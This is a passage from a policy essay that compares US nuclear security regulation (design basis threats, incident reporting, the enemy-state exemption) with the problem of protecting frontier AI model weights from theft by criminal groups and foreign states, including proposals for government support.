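OpenAI's silence in 2023 is an easier problem to fix, because the company knew about the breach. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, includes a scenario in which a foreign state steals weights. The government cannot respond to such a theft if the only people who know about it decide it doesn't matter.

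US nuclear licensees have much less discretion than AI developers over reporting thefts. They must notify the NRC within one hour of discovering the theft, attempted theft or loss of special nuclear material. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it counts the theft of weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a government stole a model for its own research, the theft might never meet that condition. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is closer to the nuclear rule. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, and asks for an initial report within five days.

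A useful reporting duty would also cover failed attempts and thefts of other sensitive material. Neither Ding's thefts nor the OpenAI breach would have met California's test, but an authority writing a DBT would want to know how the thief in each case got in or avoided detection, what they stole and how long the company took to notice. Companies could report confidentially, since publishing the details might help the next attacker.

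The deadline for reporting an incident starts when a company discovers it, so a lab that rarely looks for thefts will have little to report, and one that looks hard may seem less secure than its rivals. Nuclear material accounting avoids this problem because a plant has to take inventory on schedule whether or not it suspects a theft. A regulator could similarly require AI labs to search their logs at fixed intervals and report how far back the logs go, which systems they cover and how many test thefts the security team missed.

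## Can a fixed threat keep pace with an asset whose value keeps changing?

Regulators who write a nuclear design basis threat expect attackers to change but the plutonium to stay the same. An AI model can gain a dangerous ability within weeks of training and lose much of its commercial value within a year, while a more secure data centre may take several years to build. An authority protecting model weights would therefore have to review the model as often as it reviews the threat from attackers, and labs would have to start building some of the protection before anyone knew what the model could do.

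### Why nuclear grades stay put

Physics sets roughly how much material a bomb needs. The bomb depends on a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. In a small lump of metal, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to continue. A bare sphere of weapon-grade uranium has to weigh about 50 kg to sustain the reaction, and a bare sphere of plutonium about 10 kg.

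Weapon designers need less plutonium or uranium if they compress the metal or surround it with a material that reflects neutrons back. This is partly why experts disagree about the right thresholds for security rules, but the properties behind the thresholds don't change. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 about 700 million. A kilogram of plutonium also doesn't become less dangerous because another country has produced some. A regulator that has graded the material can therefore spend most of its later reviews on the attackers.

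### How the United States has revised its threat

The NRC has reviewed the threat with intelligence and police agencies since its first DBT rule in 1979. It made its biggest revisions to the DBT after attacks. In 1993, terrorists exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center, and an intruder drove a car through the gate of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The NRC added a vehicle bomb to the DBT the following year.

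After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took just over 19 months to issue new orders. These required operators to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the plant and screen workers more thoroughly. In 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the design basis threat rule and to consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks and threats from water and air. The final rule took effect in April 2007, more than five and a half years after the attacks. It left out attacks from the air because the NRC thought airports and airlines were better placed to prevent them.

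The NRC can update the DBT's confidential details without the delay of a new rule, provided they stay within the scope of the public text. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement, with a broad public description that rarely changes and confidential details that change often.

Revisions can also weaken protection. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, says the NRC enlarged the assumed attacking force after 2001 but has spent the past decade undoing some of its improvements under industry pressure. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has campaigned on this issue for decades. The results he reports from an earlier testing programme depend less on his opinion. By 1998, mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand.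 The NRC shut the programme down that summer.

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025, an executive order required the NRC to rewrite its rules and reduce "unnecessary burdens" in reactor security. The resulting proposal, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) published in June, is the latest revision, and it would not change the assumed attacker. Its specific amendments to part 73 of the code begin at section 73.2, so section 73.1, which contains both DBTs, would have at most its spelling corrected.

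The proposal would instead change what operators have to do about that attacker:

- Operators would have to provide "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance". The NRC considers the two equivalent, citing its own 2016 decision.
- Reactors would no longer need at least ten armed responders. With the NRC's approval, an operator could rely entirely on local police or other forces from outside the site.
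- Each reactor guard would take part in a force-on-force exercise every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold at least one exercise a year.
- A reactor would be exempt from most of the physical protection rules if its design alone, without help from guards or staff, would stop the attacker from causing a release above set dose limits.

Existing reactors could keep their current arrangements. The NRC estimates net savings over 30 years of $561 million with future savings discounted at 7% a year, or $1.01 billion at 3%. Nearly all of this would go to industry. The total savings equal $45–52 million a year, or about half a million dollars per reactor averaged across the roughly 95 US reactors.

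Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) that the existing rules reflect past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposed changes are simply meant to save owners money. It warns that police may arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists, and that the new dose limits would allow a larger radioactive release than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

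Outsiders can't settle this dispute while the number of attackers stays secret. But the proposal shows that a regulator can change the level of protection without revising the DBT. A stable standard for weights would have to specify both who the attacker is and how convincingly a lab must show that it can defeat them.

The proposal does not appear to be final yet. In February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed 23 November 2026 as the date for the final rule. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, lists a later date of 12 January 2027.

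### When uranium moved up a grade

In the same proposal, nuclear regulators take the rare step of reconsidering the asset. Ordinary reactor fuel contains up to about 5% uranium-235. High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which many small reactor designs need, contains between 5% and 20%.

US rules count uranium as strategic material only if it is enriched to 20% or more. High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is below that level, so no amount of it makes up a formula quantity, the threshold for applying the theft DBT. A site with at least 10 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% is in Category II, the middle grade.

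The security rules for Category II date from 1979. After 2001, government studies found weaknesses in them, and the NRC ordered fuel plants in the categories above and below to improve their security. It never wrote equivalent measures for Category II because only research and test reactors held such amounts at the time, and it dealt with those reactors individually.

Some scientists have since argued that HALEU is more dangerous than its grade suggests. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Lyman and four co-authors, including Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, estimated that several hundred kilograms to about a tonne of HALEU could be enough for a bomb without further enrichment.

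The proposal would require new holders of Category II material to keep it in a controlled area, detect a theft promptly and delay anyone trying to take it in bulk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could add or remove measures for a particular site. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomes this part of the proposal and sees it as recognition that HALEU is more dangerous than people had assumed. The NRC gives a narrower explanation, citing the changed threat, the gap in its rules and the new reactors that will use the fuel.

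The uranium is the same as it was in 1979, but expert opinion and the number of likely owners have changed. Regulators are only now updating the rules, some two decades after the studies. That delay was tolerable because so few sites held the material. A similar delay for AI would span many generations of models.

### How a model's value rises and falls

A model's weights are random numbers when training starts and may be among the company's most valuable assets when it ends. The file can stay the same size throughout, so an inspector can't judge the weights' value from the file's size, and someone has to test what the model can do.

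A model is often most dangerous before its release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of model that companies keep for internal use, including versions without safeguards, trained deliberately to misbehave, or with extra skill in fields such as biology. OpenAI offers vetted defenders GPT-5.4 Cyber, which has fewer restrictions than the ordinary model and additional training in hacking. Two models of the same size and design may therefore need very different protection.

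A finished model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, so a grade given when training ends could be too low six months later. People may find better ways of prompting the model, or build software that lets it use tools and work through longer tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies keep checking their protections for this reason.

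The commercial value of model weights tends to fall as rivals catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had put the gap at about a year. These estimates rely on benchmarks, and an open-weight model may match a closed one on general tests but remain well behind in a specialised skill.

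For a thief who wants a commercial advantage, this lag limits what a theft is worth:

months of advantage = months until release + lag after release − months spent copying

Suppose a thief breaks in four months before a model's release, and open-weight models match it three months after release. The thief can gain a lead of at most seven months over open-weight models. If an egress limit stretches the copying to 185 days, about one month of that lead remains. If the thief compresses the file and finishes in 12 days, more than six and a half months remain. An egress limit can thus make a theft commercially pointless even if the copy finishes, because a comparable model may by then be free to download.

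### Losing value without losing danger

This reasoning is much less reassuring about misuse. A model becomes less attractive to customers when a better rival appears, but one that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after five better models have appeared.

Protecting the weights prevents harm only if the thief could not get the same help elsewhere. Stealing a closed model adds little to what the thief can do if an open-weight model with the same dangerous skill and no effective safeguards is available. If the only comparable models are also closed, the stolen weights are as dangerous as before because the thief doesn't have those other models, even though the owner may no longer earn much from the weights.

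Defenders can sometimes reduce the danger from a stolen model. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to an attacker as companies fix those flaws. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that new ways to detect and treat disease are slower to scale up, so reducing biological risks may take longer.

A graded approach for weights would therefore need rules for lowering a grade, which are hardly necessary for plutonium. A regulator could lower the grade once tests showed that the same abilities were publicly available or that defences could now counter them. A developer's decision to retire a model should not be enough, because old weights on a forgotten backup drive may still be worth guarding even if they have no commercial value.

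### Attackers with better tools

The attacker's tools change quickly too. Rifles, trucks and portable explosives improve slowly, so a description of an attacker written in 2007 can still be useful, but hacking tools become outdated faster. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

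In 2022, a lab that took 30 days to install a fix would on average have finished more than eight months before an attack was possible. Now it would finish 29 days after an attack became possible. Individual cases vary a lot around these averages, and according to the article, automated attack-writing is a likely but unproven cause of the change. But a security plan that allowed a month for fixes would need rewriting even if the lab's enemies had not changed.

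The article also suggests that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. Before such models existed, RAND's experts judged what each class of attacker could do. An OC3 criminal group with a strong model may now manage attacks that the experts considered feasible only for OC4. But labs' own security teams can also use AI to find flaws first, often with newer models than the attackers have, which may offset some of the attackers' gains.

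A stolen model can also help the thief steal the next one, whereas stolen plutonium is no use for breaking into a second plant. If the stolen model is good at hacking, every other lab has to plan for a more capable attacker after the first theft.

The SL5 draft partly avoids outdated descriptions by defining its attacker as years ahead of the public state of the art. This definition moves forward automatically, but the lab still has to update its defences, and one that could defeat such an attacker in 2026 would have to prove it again in 2028. The NRC's list of attributes is easier to test against, but someone has to keep it up to date.

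### Two years of exposure

A regulator that sees a change coming may still be too late, because some protection takes years to build. The length of the gap is:

exposure = time to build the protection − time until the capability arrives

If a lab needs three years to build the protection and will have a dangerous model within a year, the model will be exposed for two years even if the lab starts building today, and for three years if it waits until tests confirm the danger.

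Security at nuclear sites seldom lags behind the value of the material, because the fences and guards are in place when it arrives. An AI lab often trains a new model in a data centre that is already operating, and discovers some of the model's abilities only by testing it afterwards.

The SL5 draft concentrates on measures that a lab can't add at short notice, such as building facilities, procuring hardware and developing the organisation's skills. If a model that needed SL5 appeared at the end of 2027, a lab that met the draft's target of 2028 or 2029 could still be exposed for up to two years.

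Preparation would shorten later gaps considerably. A lab that had finished the slow work could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so a year's warning would leave six months to spare. The main argument against preparing early is cost, since the lab may not end up needing the expensive buildings. But stolen weights would be a worse loss, because the lab could use the buildings for something else and couldn't recover the weights.

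A lab whose security is already behind can postpone the training run until the protection is ready. It could also keep the new model on a small isolated cluster, which would protect it sooner but limit research and sales. Either choice would make the AI industry more like the nuclear industry, where a company is not allowed to have nuclear material until it can guard it.

### Tying security to capability

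As a partial remedy, many developers promise in their safety frameworks to strengthen security when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework used RAND's scale, recommending SL2 for models that could give significant help with mass-casualty weapons and SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers.

A threshold can fail if the company tests for it too late. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. OpenAI's framework applies extra safeguards during development to models that have reached "Critical" capability or are forecast to reach it. Both approaches give some warning, but as *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out, OpenAI's rule doesn't cover internal models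 that fall below this threshold but are still riskier than its public ones, and some internal models may never undergo the tests that would trigger the safeguards.

How early a trigger has to come depends on how fast models improve. If an ability grows at a steady rate:

warning level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

The article cites a UK government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Suppose a regulator measures ability by how long a task would take a skilled person, and considers a model dangerous once it can complete 40-hour hacking tasks. The lab would then have to begin its security work when models could complete tasks of these lengths:

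| Time needed to build the protection | Ability doubles every 8 months | Ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 year | 14 hours | 5 hours |
| 3 years | 1.8 hours | 5 minutes |

If a security measure takes six months to put in place, a lab can start work when a model manages 14-hour tasks. For a three-year project, the threshold would be five-minute tasks. That threshold is useless because nearly every recent model would exceed it. Capability thresholds therefore suit measures that a lab can switch on quickly, such as tighter egress limits or fewer authorised users. Buildings and special hardware need a fixed date, as in the SL5 draft.

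*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes another kind of trigger. A company would list all its internal models, pick out those that pose more risk than its best public model, and protect them against at least an OC4 attacker by default. This would protect a dangerous research version even if it hadn't crossed a fixed threshold. But a closed public model is a flawed baseline, because a thief could remove the safeguards that limit what customers can do. The best open-weight model would be a safer baseline for deciding which weights no longer need strong protection.

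### Who can move the thresholds

In most cases the company decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and it can also rewrite the threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises and the company's leadership decides.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many set thresholds using words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition, so a regulator couldn't enforce them. It was also often unclear who could make or veto a final decision. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice.

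The study also found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders shows how this can happen without changing the capability threshold. The company made that change in May 2025, eight days before it activated its Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, partly because rivals would carry on.

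Companies have legitimate reasons to revise their frameworks. Early thresholds were guesses, and better tests may show that some were too strict. But without a record of what changed and why, outsiders can't tell whether a company has corrected a mistake or weakened its protections. California's frontier AI law now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their framework. It also allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but a company that weakens a commitment is then held only to the weaker version.

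The NRC has to publish its reasons and take comments before it changes a rule. For the 2007 DBT, this took 16 months from proposal to final text. An AI regulator could not wait that long to tighten a standard after a sudden jump in capability. It could instead order stronger protection first and write the permanent rule later, as the NRC did in 2003. Requests to weaken the standard could still go through the slower process, where the developer would show that the model had become less dangerous or that the original threshold was wrong.

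## Can a private company be asked to stop a foreign state?

A regulator has to decide how strong an attacker a company should have to defeat. US nuclear law excuses reactor owners from defending against enemy states. AI security specialists worry most about theft by foreign states, so if AI regulation copied this rule, labs would have no duty to stop the main threat to their weights.

### The exemption for enemy states

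The exemption is section 50.13 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*. A company applying for a reactor licence does not have to provide design features or other measures specifically to protect the plant against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person".

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted the rule in 1967 amid concern that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. The NRC later explained that the rule's main purpose was to make clear that private owners were not responsible for attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The NRC kept this exemption after the September 11 attacks. In August 2007, four months after the current DBT took effect, it included the same exemption in its rules for newer kinds of licence and design approval,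 under the heading *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007).

The exemption is an imperfect precedent for AI labs because it covers "attacks and destructive acts, including sabotage", not theft. It also applies to reactors and certain other nuclear plants, while the fuel plants that must meet the theft DBT hold a different kind of licence. The rule makes the government responsible for defending against a foreign army, but it was not written for a foreign spy who copies a file.

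### What a private guard force can defeat

The DBT sets a second limit, based on what attackers can do rather than who sent them. According to the NRC, it represents the largest adversary against which private security forces "can reasonably be expected to defend". The NRC calls any stronger attacker "beyond-DBT", whether or not it is an enemy of the United States. Guards who can defeat a small team of terrorists should therefore also be able to defeat a team of the same size and skill sent by a foreign government.

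The main reason for the limit is legal. Private guards can generally carry only weapons available to civilians, although in 2005 Congress allowed the NRC to authorise more powerful ones. The NRC considered it unreasonable to set a DBT that guards could meet only with weapons they were not allowed to have.

The NRC applied the same reasoning to attacks from the air. Of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule, about 820 called for steel shields around reactors or similar protection against aircraft. The NRC replied that actively stopping an aircraft would take military weapons, such as ground-based missiles, and that this was the Defense Department's job. Reactor owners instead had to prepare to limit the damage from a crash. In 2009, the NRC also required new reactors to be designed to withstand a crash, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

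Several commenters suspected that cost was the real reason for the limit. The NRC denied this, citing a 1987 court decision that it may not consider cost when deciding how much protection the public needs. But it said it could consider cost in its confidential guidance on how to comply, which also specifies the attackers' weapons.

An AI lab could rely much less on the legal argument. It cannot legally break into an attacker's computers or tap foreign communications, but no law stops it from isolating its network, encrypting its weights or building shielded rooms. The defenses it could "reasonably" be expected to adopt would depend mostly on money and lost research time. An AI regulator would therefore have to weigh costs openly, which the NRC says it cannot do when setting the DBT.

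### The industry's influence on the limit

In 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the NRC's 2003 revision of the DBT. It found the process generally logical. But the NRC's threat analysts had sent their draft to the nuclear industry for comment, and some of their later changes matched the industry's objections. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. The GAO concluded that the process made the DBT appear to be based on what the industry thought it could feasibly defend against rather than on what terrorists might do.

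The auditors recommended that a separate office collect the industry's comments so that the analysts could work without pressure. They also wanted explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force should have to defeat, because the NRC's commissioners had none.

The same complaint came up in the 2007 rulemaking, because the NRC had shown drafts of the confidential details to the industry's main trade group but not to the public. The NRC replied that the group had the necessary clearance and needed the information to help plants prepare, and that two state governments had also seen the drafts. It also said it had received no private comments during that rulemaking. The GAO's criticism concerned the earlier revision, so this reply does not address it.

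In January 2009, NRC staff proposed giving the assumed attackers more capabilities. The commissioners split two to two, so the proposal failed. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics complain the DBT leaves out weapons terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades. The industry answers that plants have far more guards than the required minimum and can call on outside forces.

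An AI regulator would depend even more on the companies it oversees, because many of the people who understand a frontier lab's systems work there. They would have to help write a realistic standard, and their employers would benefit if it assumed a weaker attacker. The GAO's recommendation to separate threat analysts from industry comments would be easy to adopt.

### An attacker with a billion dollars

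The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues starts from the attacker that the nuclear rule leaves out. Its *Threat Model* section describes the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions, which match RAND's highest category, OC5. RAND's figures for the lower categories show how large the step up to OC5 is.

| Attacker | Comparable effort | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
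| OC3, such as a major criminal group | 10 people | several months | up to $1 million |
| OC4, a standard operation by a leading state | 100 people | one year | up to $10 million |
| OC5, a state's top priority | 1,000 people | years | up to $1 billion |

If the OC5 operation lasts three years, its $1 billion budget comes to about $333,000 per person per year, which is not extravagant for experts and their equipment. But the attackers also start with their government's existing infrastructure and access. They may already control a telecoms network or have an agent at one of the lab's suppliers, and the budget doesn't have to cover either.

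The draft's main example is a lab close to fully automating AI research. Most of its model's economic value would come from the lab's own use rather than from selling access. A rival state would have a strong reason to steal such a model, or to sabotage it if theft proved too difficult. The model might also be easier to defend than today's products, because with few outside users it would need much less outgoing bandwidth.

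The table also makes a company's duty easier to define, because it separates state operations into two levels, and OC5 has a hundred times the budget of OC4. A regulator could require a lab to defeat OC4, the routine operations that a leading state runs against many targets, and treat OC5, a state's top-priority operations, as beyond what a company can handle alone. This would follow the NRC's practice of defining attackers by their capabilities. The government would then be responsible for stopping the most damaging theft, and would need some way to do it.

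### Where the labs stand

The leading labs do not yet reliably meet even the level below OC4. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is not meant to stop states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both labs' security, said on the record that neither fully met SL3.

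Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The criticism is fair, because outsiders cannot see many of the measures that separate one level from the next. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report. Still, withstanding a top-priority state operation would require security two levels above Anthropic's reported rating, and the company does not claim to have it.

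Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 still excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use novel chains of zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) from its scope. According to the security blog rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), the company says no frontier developer can stop such attackers. Its current protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies.

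This exclusion resembles the nuclear one, except that Anthropic wrote it for itself, and no one else has taken on the job of stopping the attackers it excludes. When the government wrote section 50.13, the armed forces were already there to deal with the attackers that section excluded.

Anthropic also expects the gap to be hard to close, because it keeps adding data centres from providers whose security varies and because better models make its attackers more capable. It adds that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as it makes distillation and other ways of extracting a model's abilities more difficult. A lab that improves its defences against extraction may therefore also need to strengthen its protection against weight theft.

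The risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including egress limits, two-person approval and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. According to rud.is, Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Secrecy about weaknesses is reasonable, and the NRC also keeps its numbers secret. But the NRC can inspect a plant and refuse to approve its security plan, whereas no US agency has to approve Anthropic's.

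### Can anyone keep a state out?

Some sceptics think trying to protect model weights from foreign states is hopeless, or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Miles Brundage sets out their case in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* before arguing against it. They argue that attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government's personnel office, and the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which Iran had tried hard to protect.

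These examples are weaker evidence that weights can't be protected than they seem. The personnel office had weak defences, so its failure is poor evidence about a well-protected target. At Natanz, the attackers had to get a small program into an isolated network, while someone stealing weights has to get terabytes out. Natanz is much better evidence that a determined state could sabotage a model, and the SL5 draft aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

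The sceptics are on firmer ground about repeated attempts. Suppose a lab's defences are so good that a top-priority operation has only a 20% chance of success. If three states each try once, and their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 49% of the time:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

A defence that stopped four out of five such operations would be remarkable, but would still fall well short of what the NRC calls high assurance.

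Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, accepts that labs probably can't protect most of their algorithmic secrets from states. Like RAND, he thinks weights are easier to defend. He compares ideal security for them to a deep vault with a few well-understood channels in and out. He also points out that no one has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on an American city, even though armed forces have to keep them ready for use.

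The US government owns its nuclear weapons and has spent billions of dollars protecting them, so they don't show whether a private company can keep out a foreign state. They are also physical objects, so someone would notice if one were stolen. A weapon design can be copied, as model weights can, and the spy Klaus Fuchs got one out of Los Alamos.

Brundage's other example, certificate authorities, is closer to model weights. These organisations vouch for the identity of websites and hold private keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The keys are easy to copy and billions of people depend on them, yet thefts are rare. But a key can sit inside one small device and perform one simple operation, while a model may need to run on thousands of chips. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar used its keys in place to issue hundreds of false certificates. An intruder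 could misuse a well-guarded model in the same way.

Brundage doesn't promise perfect protection. He wants to make stealing weights cost far more than recreating them, and this goal can be written as a simple comparison:

expected cost of a successful theft = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

If an attempt costs $1 billion and has a 20% chance of success, a state should expect to spend $5 billion for each model it steals. Theft is no cheaper than training if the model cost $5 billion to create, but much cheaper if it cost $20 billion. To make stealing the $20 billion model as expensive as training it, the lab would have to cut the chance of success to 5%. Defences therefore have to improve as training becomes more expensive. The comparison assumes that the state could train the model itself. A state that cannot get enough chips may be willing to pay much more.

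The sceptics' strictest claim, that no defence can work, goes further than the evidence. There is also little evidence that an SL5 facility would succeed, because no one has built and tested one. The practical objection, about the burden on labs, is harder to dismiss. Rosen says in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) that stronger security would require labs to isolate systems, control suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow the development of models.

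### When no one calls for help

The nuclear division of labour works because a violent attack is obvious. If attackers are too strong for a plant's guards, the NRC expects the guards to keep fighting, losing effectiveness gradually rather than all at once, while the plant calls for help. After 2001, the NRC required plants to notify it of an attack within 15 minutes, and plants have response plans with local police. In March 2006, the NRC rehearsed for an aircraft attack with the FBI, the military's Northern Command and the Department of Homeland Security.

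Several commenters asked the NRC to define exactly where the owner's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC refused because it considered a clear boundary neither possible nor desirable, and preferred that both sides contribute whatever resources they have. This vagueness is tolerable when everyone can see the attack and respond to it.

A spy who copies weights may leave nothing to respond to. The value of government help after an attack begins depends on whether anyone asks for it:

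chance of stopping the attack = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *g*

Here *c* is the company's chance of stopping the attack alone, *a* is the chance that someone raises the alarm if the company fails, and *g* is the chance that the government then stops it in time. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the alarm matters.

| | Armed raid | Silent copying |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops it alone (*c*) | 20% | 20% |
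| Someone raises the alarm (*a*) | 99% | 10% |
| Government then stops it (*g*) | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of stopping the attack | 75% | 26% |

A perfect government response would raise the second total only from 26% to 28%. If the government instead helped the lab raise its own chance from 20% to 60%, the total would be 63%. So most of the government's help against espionage has to come before the attack.

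Even a prompt alarm might not help much. Police can surround a reactor, but a fast copy over the internet could finish before a government team had logged in. In the aircraft case, the NRC could also limit the damage by requiring plants to keep the fuel cool after a crash. A lab has no comparable way to contain the harm once a foreign state has a working copy of its model.

The government also does less to deter foreign spying than military attack. A military attack on an American reactor would be an act of war, and the prospect of retaliation protects the plant even when no troops are nearby. States spy on each other constantly, and the usual penalties are expulsions, sanctions and indictments of people who may never stand trial. An AI company therefore can't make the assumption behind the 1967 rule for reactor owners, that the government is holding off the strongest attackers.

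### What government help could look like

Nevo thinks SL5 is achievable, but not by companies on their own. He argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation, and that no one is likely to build one without government support. He proposes a two-to-three-year national effort, coordinated from the White House, to give labs and agencies the option to use SL5 when they need it.

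Much of this effort would give companies help they can't buy. The government would share protections against hardware tampering that it has so far kept to itself. Intelligence agencies would warn labs about plans to steal or sabotage their models, and would speed up clearances so that key staff could read the warnings. Rosen has also called for labs to receive classified threat assessments. Such warnings could alert labs to some attacks that their own monitoring would miss.

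Nevo also wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months in realistic exercises. They would use unknown software flaws, break-ins, deception and the credentials of real insiders. This would be the nearest equivalent to the NRC's mock assaults, and commercial testers could not match it. The team would still have fewer people and less time than a real OC5 operation.

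The most ambitious part is a set of secure data centres that the government would own and run with private partners, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The government would start with small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found after training to need stronger protection. The full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

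This would be a clear departure from how the United States protects commercial reactors. The NRC has opposed federal guards at nuclear plants since a 1976 study, mainly because two groups of security staff would answer to different bosses in an emergency. A secure data centre could have a similar problem if government guards wanted to cut a connection and the company wanted to keep a model running. But the closest nuclear precedent for defending against foreign states is the weapons complex, where the government owns the sites and contractors operate many of them. If some weights become as important to national security as weapons designs, the weapons complex may be a better precedent than a licensed power plant.

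Government custody would not automatically make the weights safe. In June 2026, an official said Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had told a hearing that the model broke into almost all of those systems within hours. The tests gave agencies a chance to fix the flaws, but they are also a reason to doubt that a classified network would be enough to protect the weights.

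Companies may also be reluctant to show intelligence agencies their weakest points, especially during a dispute with the government. The Associated Press described growing tension between Anthropic, which was worried about military uses of its AI, and the Trump administration, which was restricting some of the company's models. An agency that found a flaw in widely used software might also prefer to keep it secret for use in its own operations abroad.

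These problems affect what the law could fairly require of a lab. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says the labs could do much more and should have to. Such a requirement is easy to defend for measures a company controls, such as limiting who can copy the weights or watching outgoing traffic, even if the likely thief is a state. It would be harder to justify punishing a lab that had taken those measures and then lost its weights to an operation that only an intelligence agency could have foreseen. Against such attackers, a regulator would have to specify the government's duties to the company as well as the company's duties to the public.

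## Who could set one threat for companies competing across borders?

To divide duties between a company and the government, someone needs authority over the company and every place that holds its weights. The NRC has comparable authority over US nuclear plants because it licenses each site. Nobody has such authority over a frontier AI developer, which may rent computers from other firms, keep copies of one model in several countries and compete with companies that answer to another government.

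### Why reactor owners comply

A US company can't run a reactor without an NRC licence, and the NRC can order a plant to close. In March 1987, it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $1.2 million in revenue each day it is idle (1,000 × 24 × $50), so an owner has good reason to pay for guards.

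The owner also can't move the reactor to a country with weaker rules. Many owners can pass security costs on to customers, because the state commissions that set electricity prices let utilities recover reasonable spending. Owners that sell into competitive markets have no such guarantee. Funding is even more dependable for the only two Category I fuel plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, which have to meet the theft DBT. They mainly make fuel for the US Navy, so the government is their main customer.

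An AI developer needs no federal licence to train a model, and it can put its next data centre in another country. It often rents computing from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, in which case it owns the weights but doesn't control the building, the guards or the machines. It also has to recover its security spending from customers who could switch to a cheaper rival.

### Each state chooses its own attacker

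Countries do not share a single design basis threat in nuclear security either. Under the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, each country is entirely responsible for protecting the material on its territory, and should base its protection on its own assessment of the threat. IAEA guidance follows the same principle, so two neighbouring countries may prepare for attackers of quite different strength.

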